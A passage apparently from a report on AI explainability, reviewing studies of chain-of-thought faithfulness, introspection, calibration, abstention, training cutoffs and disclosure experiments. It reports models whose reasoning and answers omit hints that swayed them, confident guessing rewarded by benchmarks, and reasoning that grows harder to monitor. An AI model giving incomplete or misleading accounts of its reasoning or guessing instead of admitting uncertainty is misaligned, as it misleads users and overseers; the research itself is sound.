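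Some of the 50 answers may have moved to the professor's option by chance. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that testers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. In the example, about 5 answers moved to each option that nobody had hinted at. If 5 of the 50 also moved by chance, and none of those 5 acknowledge the professor, the rate becomes 20/45, or 44%.

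### Results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' explanations generally gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

Anthropic's researchers applied the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six types of hint into questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of candour. Rewarding the models for correct answers during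 training raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

Young ran a larger test in 2026, using the same six types of hint with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting those from one type that Young left out of the comparison because it changed only 186. That type moved the hinted option to first place. The other five gave these results:

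| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

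The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate depended little on model size. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed to the higher rate. The two studies therefore don't show that models improved from 25% to 70% in a year.

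The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge, so two developers could publish very different figures for the same model. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% in the main figures. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the answer independently would pass the keyword check but might fail with Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge.

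These rates all describe the reasoning text, which many users never open. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Some gap is unsurprising because answers are shorter, but a patient who reads only a chatbot's answer would usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

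### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

An explanation, like a brief tornado warning, can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. A model performs a vast number of calculations at once, so no readable paragraph could list every influence.

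They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied other tests to it. One test replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer then changed in more than 20% of cases, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also sampled the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for two others. With hints in the form of tags or marks on the page, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

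The repeated samples are less reassuring than they look. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%

A user normally reads one explanation, and in this case it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

The test with three dots also leaves a problem unsolved. A hint might lead a model to write an argument for option B, and that argument might then lead it to answer B. The argument would be a real part of the process, but the reader wouldn't know what prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this pattern, in which part of the hint's effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. Their objection rules out calling every such explanation a fabrication, but the omission can still mislead. If a loan applicant's postcode had changed the decision, a letter that discussed only her income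 would mislead her even if every sentence in it were true.

Critics also object that hints are artificial, since a real patient seldom pastes an answer key into a question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints. It describes models giving the same answer to questions that contradict each other, which is one sign of inaccurate reasoning. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether film A came out before film B, say yes again when asked whether B came out before A, and give a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but some of their reasoning was still inaccurate. Ordinary questions also contain influences much like the hints, such as the expert opinion in a patient's message that says "my sister, who is a nurse, thinks it's a migraine."

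### Hints that take work to use

The hints in these studies are easy to use because a model can copy the letter without working anything out. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model could guess the right option in Anthropic's original set-up, so METR used difficult mathematics questions with no options. The hints ranged from the plain answer to a puzzle that led to it.

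METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint test, because reasoning that shows the steps passes even if it gives a false source for them. In METR's made-up example, the model says it got the instructions for a calculation from a dream, then works through the calculation correctly. The standard is good enough for a safety team watching for misuse of a clue, but not for a user who wants to know where an answer came from.

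Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar difference between simple and hard hints across 11 newer models. A hard hint might number the letters from A = 0 and say that the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. Since (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, the hint points to C. Dhoot counted how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points for simple hints, with GPT-5.5 the highest, and was never more than 5 points for hard hints.

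Written reasoning thus seems most informative when a model can't complete a task without it, but newer models can do more without it. Dhoot found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without writing out any steps, while most of the other models could not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that its reasoning is harder to monitor than the previous model's. Davies and Bearman add that, according to OpenAI, the range of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning has grown greatly. METR's three cases in 21,272 may therefore be a poor guide to models released since.

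### Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

A loan applicant may care less about what went on inside the model than about whether a different income would have changed the result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test around this kind of question. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's profile, and recorded its answer and explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a slightly different case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

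gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the pairs came from real data on subjects such as heart disease and income. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer, so they probably contain some information that an outsider could not infer from the answer.

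Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

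Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on planted errors will become less useful as models improve and stop falling for them. They quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dhoot's results suggest that the hint test isn't obsolete yet, since all 11 models still followed simple hints. Prediction is still the better test for people affected by decisions, because it measures something they can use. But it doesn't show that an explanation describes the actual calculation, since two quite different processes can give the same answers to similar cases.

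### Whether models can report their internal states

A model could explain itself more reliably if it had some access to its own calculations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such access at Anthropic by altering a model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed while processing text. To represent the idea of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a passage in capitals and subtracted those for an ordinary passage. He then added the difference to the activations during a different conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

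Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength. The other models did worse. In the example with capital letters, the model reported the intrusion before the change had affected its visible text, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up other details in their reports.

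Later work disagrees about how to interpret such results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the reports track only that something is unusual, not the internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link between hidden activations and reports, since changing the activations changed the reports while the visible input stayed the same. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected "pain" states that altered models' behaviour and were still detectable by researchers where the answer formed. The models could be trained to name these states without error, but without that training they reported them no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

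A model may contain information about an influence that its own account leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a monitoring model that read the full text. After the reasoning, they did better than the monitor.

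Lindsey tested whether a model can notice a planted idea. That is much easier than identifying which of thousands of ordinary influences led to a diagnosis, so even a perfect score would not show that a chatbot's reasons are reliable. Developers have no good basis for presenting a model's answer to "why did you say that?" as a record of what happened.

### What a developer can truthfully say

If a product shows the model's original reasoning text rather than a summary written afterwards, the developer can describe it as text the model generated before answering. The developer can add that the text often contains useful information but may omit things that affected the answer or give reasons that did not. The developer should not label the text "how the system reached this decision".

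A test result would make the caution more informative, as long as the developer gives the conditions. Another team could check a claim such as "When a planted expert opinion changed the model's answer to a medical question, its reasoning acknowledged the opinion in 54% of cases", especially if the developer also says who or what judged the reasoning. "Our reasoning is 90% faithful" means little without such details. Davies and Bearman recommend publishing results for rationalisation, scaffolding and hidden content, in several subject areas and from both before and after post-training. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had published the full set.

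Developers can make stronger claims about the parts of a system whose workings they can record. If a fixed flowchart sent a patient to urgent care because she mentioned chest pain, the hospital's software can log the rule and show it to her. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that extends this idea to some questions for language models. The model translates the question into a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Anyone can then verify how the program produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions, such as whether a headache needs a doctor. For those, the developer can show which documents the system retrieved and which rules it applied, and say that the rest of the explanation is the model's own account.

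## Tests of whether a system knows when it does not know

An explanation can describe exactly how a system reached an answer that it should not have given. NIST's 2021 report reviewed no tests of whether a system knows when it does not know, but researchers have since built many. The results depend heavily on why the system doesn't know the answer.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a patient uses a hospital chatbot meant for questions about symptoms and medicines. It can reach a limit in four ways:

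- *Outside the intended domain*: she asks whether she can deduct her prescriptions from her taxes.
- *A fact never learned*: she asks about a rare side effect that the training data mentions once or not at all.
- *An event after the training cutoff*: she asks whether her inhaler is safe, and the manufacturer recalled it last week.
- *No determinate answer*: she asks how many tablets to take without saying how strong they are.

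More training data could teach the chatbot about the side effect, but it couldn't reveal the strength of tablets that the patient hasn't described. Researchers call missing knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty and inherent ambiguity "aleatoric" uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, language models have no mechanism for estimating which kind of uncertainty applies. The distinction matters because the chatbot should admit that it doesn't know the side effect but ask the patient about the tablets.

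### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction. Take ten invented answers in three groups:

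| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | Yes | High |
| 2 | 94% | Yes | High |
| 3 | 90% | No | High |
| 4 | 86% | Yes | High |
| 5 | 82% | Yes | High |
| 6 | 68% | Yes | Middle |
| 7 | 60% | No | Middle |
| 8 | 52% | Yes | Middle |
| 9 | 45% | No | Low |
| 10 | 35% | No | Low |

The high group has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%. The figures are 60% and 67% for the middle group, and 40% and 0% for the low group. So

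ECE = (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 6.7) + (0.2 × 40) = 15 percentage points

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With all ten answers in one group, the average confidence is 71%, the accuracy is 60% and the ECE drops to 11 points. A developer that publishes an ECE should therefore say how it grouped the answers.

A low ECE doesn't make a system useful either. If the system had given 60% for every answer, its ECE here would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

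Training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI that compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely after pre-training but not after reinforcement learning.

### Answering less in order to err less

A system that may abstain needs two figures. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system in the example answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, the results are:

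| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 75% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 85% | 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 90% | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate but leaves more people without an answer. Moving from 75% to 85%, however, increases the error rate because it discards a correct answer and keeps answer 3, which had high confidence but was wrong.

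A system's error rate and the number of questions it declines are each easy to improve if nobody checks the other. A hospital told that a chatbot made "no errors in testing" should ask how many questions it declined.

### A scoring rule that stops rewarding guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing when they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Such tests can also rank the worse model first. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model says "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If the second guesses, it scores about 64 and ranks higher, despite giving about 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know"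 below an answer containing made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would help while the main tests still reward it.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and tell the model so in the question. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

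p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Multiplying out the brackets gives −*pt* on both sides, and cancelling it leaves *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model is more than *t* sure.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2, so it should abstain. Under this rule, the model that abstains keeps its 60 points, while the model that guesses falls to 64 − 108 = −44.

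The rule helps only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. In the table of ten answers, the system earns 4 − 3 = 1 point by answering when its confidence is above 75%. It would have earned 2 points by answering only above 90%, because its high confidence levels were overstated.

Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for an error rises. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". The test doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 1/365 for a guess at somebody's birthday.

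*Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four models. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a particular politician was vice president. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple check: the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Subtracting the published scores from one another gives these approximate shares:

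| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

With the check, GPT-5's error rate on the questions it answered fell from about 47% to 25%. But every model also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, the check improved all four scores.

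When the question stated the scoring rule, the models also abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Users rarely state a threshold, a practical weakness of this method that the *Nature* paper acknowledges. A patient won't type that she needs to be 90% sure. The deployer could put the threshold in the chatbot's standing instructions, but somebody would still have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

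### Facts that a model may not have learned

SimpleQA's questions resemble trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers subjects closer to people's work. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question is about the heating value of a type of coal, to one decimal place. Models get no web search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

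Two of their measures concern knowledge limits:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy (36%) but guessed much less often, which gave it the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

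Models have since improved a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro once led Artificial Analysis' scoreboard with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led it with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Those two numbers imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). It fails to get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Even the best model overall therefore answers wrongly more than half the time when it lacks the right answer. It makes few errors mainly because it answers most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

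A hospital might reasonably prefer either kind of model, but one score isn't enough to choose between them. A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question. The lowest rate on the board that GPT-6 Astra led was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Results also vary by subject. In 2025, models from three companies led the six fields, so an overall score is a poor substitute for a score on the hospital's own subject.

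### Questions without an answer, and the effect of reasoning

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do with questions that can't be answered. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: the answer is unknown, the question assumes something false, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others are mathematics and science problems with everything except the final question deleted.

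Another language model judged which responses were abstentions, counting any that avoided a definite answer, including requests for more detail. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. Some abstained almost perfectly on a set with unknown answers, but some hardly ever abstained on MediQ, a medical set. Size made almost no difference, and the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

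Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, which rules out most other explanations. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had raised accuracy. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words) generally made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one set of unsolvable problems it abstained less well.

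The likely cause is the reward, which gives credit for a correct final answer. The training problems normally have one, so a model never gains by pointing out that a number is missing. The stages of post-training can be compared in Tülu 3, a family of open models, because its developers released a copy from each stage. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing background. The last stage, which rewards answers that software can check, reduced abstention.

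Models can detect uncertainty that their final answers leave out. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet they still failed to abstain. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) helped with little increase in needless refusals, and hospitals could do this now.

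AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and its finding may not hold for newer ones. On Artificial Analysis' current test, Fable 5.2 has net scores of 64, 65 and 67 at its three highest reasoning settings, with accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79%. Wrong answers stay at 12% or 13%, so the extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause more guessing. But all the questions in that test have answers, and testing autumn 2026 models on unanswerable questions would be more informative.

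### Stated and effective training cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff can mislead users. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

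One study estimated each model's effective cutoff by finding which month's version of Wikipedia the model predicted best. It measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. Pythia and two other models trained on a dataset called the Pile best predicted the versions from March 2020, the month the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. RedPajamas' training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

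Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its new releases contain many old pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajamas' data were versions from before 2023. Software for removing duplicates also missed copies that differed only in spacing or footnote numbers, so old versions accumulated. Pythia matched its date so well partly because the Pile's creators deliberately included the 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers removed the duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

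Knowledge can also run past the stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that it may do so by a few months, and recommends a model's release date as the only safe upper limit. To measure this for recent models, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They defined the boundary as the first month in which a model's accuracy has fallen to its later, low level:

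| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range when they resampled the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

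The matches for Gemini and Claude are only partly reassuring, because the boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began falling in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic policy. A model may also know little about events before its cutoff. Haiku 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly for January 2025 and 27% for February, when guessing would give 25%.

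For facts a model does know, accuracy can drop steeply. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings from memory and required an answer every time. Its answers were right or nearly right in 87% of cases before the decline and 31% after the boundary.

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is less reliable than reading its documentation. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B was July 2024, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025). The benchmark measured a cutoff of September 2023, and the model answered September 2021 when asked. The model declined 5.9% of questions about events before the measured cutoff and 32.2% of those about later events, so it attempted most questions about events it could hardly have known about.

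A model's facts may not all date from the same time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current for a cutoff of about 2023 and others were out of date, so the answers did not match any single year. Developers could partly address this by publishing a measured cutoff date for each main subject. Google already does something similar for Gemini 3.8 Flash, giving January 2025 as the limit for some subjects.

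### Where a confidence can come from

To decide whether to abstain on a question, a system needs a confidence estimate for that specific answer, which a cutoff for the whole model doesn't provide. There are three common ways to get this estimate.

The model computes *token probabilities* as it picks each word, so using them takes almost no extra computation. They work best when an answer can take only one form, such as A, B, C or D. In free text, the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same fact, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and appear unsure when it isn't. Post-training also distorts the probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* explains that fine-tuning often gives the model's most likely word too high a probability.

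*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times and treating agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so this test would have shown that it did not know the answer. The SimpleQA experiment used the smallest version, generating two answers and comparing them, which takes roughly three times as many model runs as answering once.

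Agreement between repeated answers is a better sign that a model knows the answer when the question has many possible answers. If a model guesses at random among *k* equally likely options, two guesses match with probability 1/k. That is about 0.3% for a birthday but 50% for a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs are safe together. Five guesses at a yes-or-no question would all match only about 6% of the time, but generating five answers takes about five times as much compute as generating one.

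Sampling a model's answer repeatedly will not expose an error that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. Outdated facts cause the same problem. A model trained before an inhaler was recalled may well say in every sample that the inhaler is safe. Samples can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because a question such as "what should I cook tonight?" has many good answers.

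*Asking the model* how sure it is takes one extra sentence and works with any chatbot. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated confidence was unreliable or did not carry over to new kinds of question. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who used training to make stated confidence more reliable.

Repeated sampling is probably the best default for factual questions where an error could do serious harm, because it tests the model's behavior rather than its statements about itself. Whatever the method, the developer should check the confidence figures against known answers in the subject where people will use them. A 90% confidence threshold chosen using trivia questions could let through far more errors on questions about drug interactions. Testing whether patients read "90% sure" correctly requires experiments with people.

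### Which limits a document can list

| Limit | What a document can state in advance | What only the running system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the intended domain | Intended uses, users and kinds of input | Detect that this message falls outside them |
| Fact never learned | Error rates and coverage for each subject | Flag the particular answer |
| Event after the cutoff | A measured date for each subject | Detect that the answer may have changed, and search |
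| No determinate answer | Details that users must supply | Ask for the one that is missing |

The training cutoff is best disclosed in a document, because it is the same for every user and outsiders can check it. A running chatbot also has access to today's date, so if its cutoff was a year ago, it could attach a warning to any answer about recalls or current guidance without estimating its confidence.

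Developers can also state a system's intended domain, and they can enforce it if the system is narrow. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It would never hallucinate, but few people would choose it over a chatbot. None of the benchmarks above tests whether a chatbot stays within its domain, because the domain depends on the deployer. A hospital, for example, has to write its own test that mixes tax and veterinary questions with questions the chatbot should answer.

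Nobody can list all the facts a model never learned, but a document can report that the model answers 10% of questions about rare diseases wrongly. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to allow such questions. It doesn't help a patient judge a single answer, so she needs the system to flag or withhold that answer if it may be wrong. Advance warning helps even less when a question has no determinate answer because the patient left out necessary information. A leaflet can remind her to mention the strength of her tablets, but a chatbot that asks for it will also help patients who never read the leaflet.

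## Experiments on how disclosures change users' decisions

A patient warned that a chatbot's answer is uncertain may still follow a wrong answer, or may ignore a correct one because of the warning. To find out how often each happens, researchers show different disclosures to randomly chosen groups and compare their decisions.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose 100 patients ask a hospital chatbot whether they need to see a doctor today, and it advises 80 of them correctly. There are only two possible answers, so a patient who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. These are invented results for three versions of the chatbot:

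| Version | Accept right advice (of 80) | Accept wrong advice (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Warning that patients heed mainly when the advice is wrong | 76 | 8 | 40% | 5% | 88 |
| Warning that makes patients doubt all the advice | 60 | 12 | 60% | 25% | 68 |

The warning that makes patients doubt everything reduces over-reliance, but they would have done better with no warning. If the system is right a share *a* of the time, then for a question with two answers

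change in right decisions = (1 − a) × (fall in over-reliance) − a × (rise in under-reliance)

The more accurate the system, the more it costs when people lose confidence in its correct answers.

People's stated trust in a system often doesn't match their decisions, though it is easier to measure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, participants reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in a simple model whose formula they could see than in a more complicated hidden one. But their own estimates were no closer to the simple model's.

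Users' ratings of usefulness can also be a poor guide to whether a disclosure improves their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that 57% of people judging beer reviews rated an AI useful when it showed only its confidence, and 70% did when it also highlighted phrases that a person had chosen to explain its answers. The highlights did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

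### Warnings in the chatbot's own words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether a short admission of uncertainty changes what people do. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search elsewhere.

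The researchers based the answers on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. One group saw plain answers. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The estimated averages were:

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
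| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges also seemed to help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is possibly because people understood the two wordings differently. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted.

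The hedges reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. On questions the AI got wrong, people given plain answers were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. Of those without the AI, 93% reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those given plain answers.

People's beliefs about the system's ability and honesty barely differed between the groups, but first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. Those hedges also produced the most correct answers, so a company that chose wording by how much customers wanted to come back would have rejected them.

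Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so right answers were as likely to carry one as wrong answers. This makes it possible to estimate when a hedge does more good than harm:

| Hedge | Correct decisions when the AI was right: without hedge, with hedge | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong: without hedge, with hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
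| Impersonal | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. By the formula above, it breaks even when the share of hedged answers that are right is

8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) ≈ 74%

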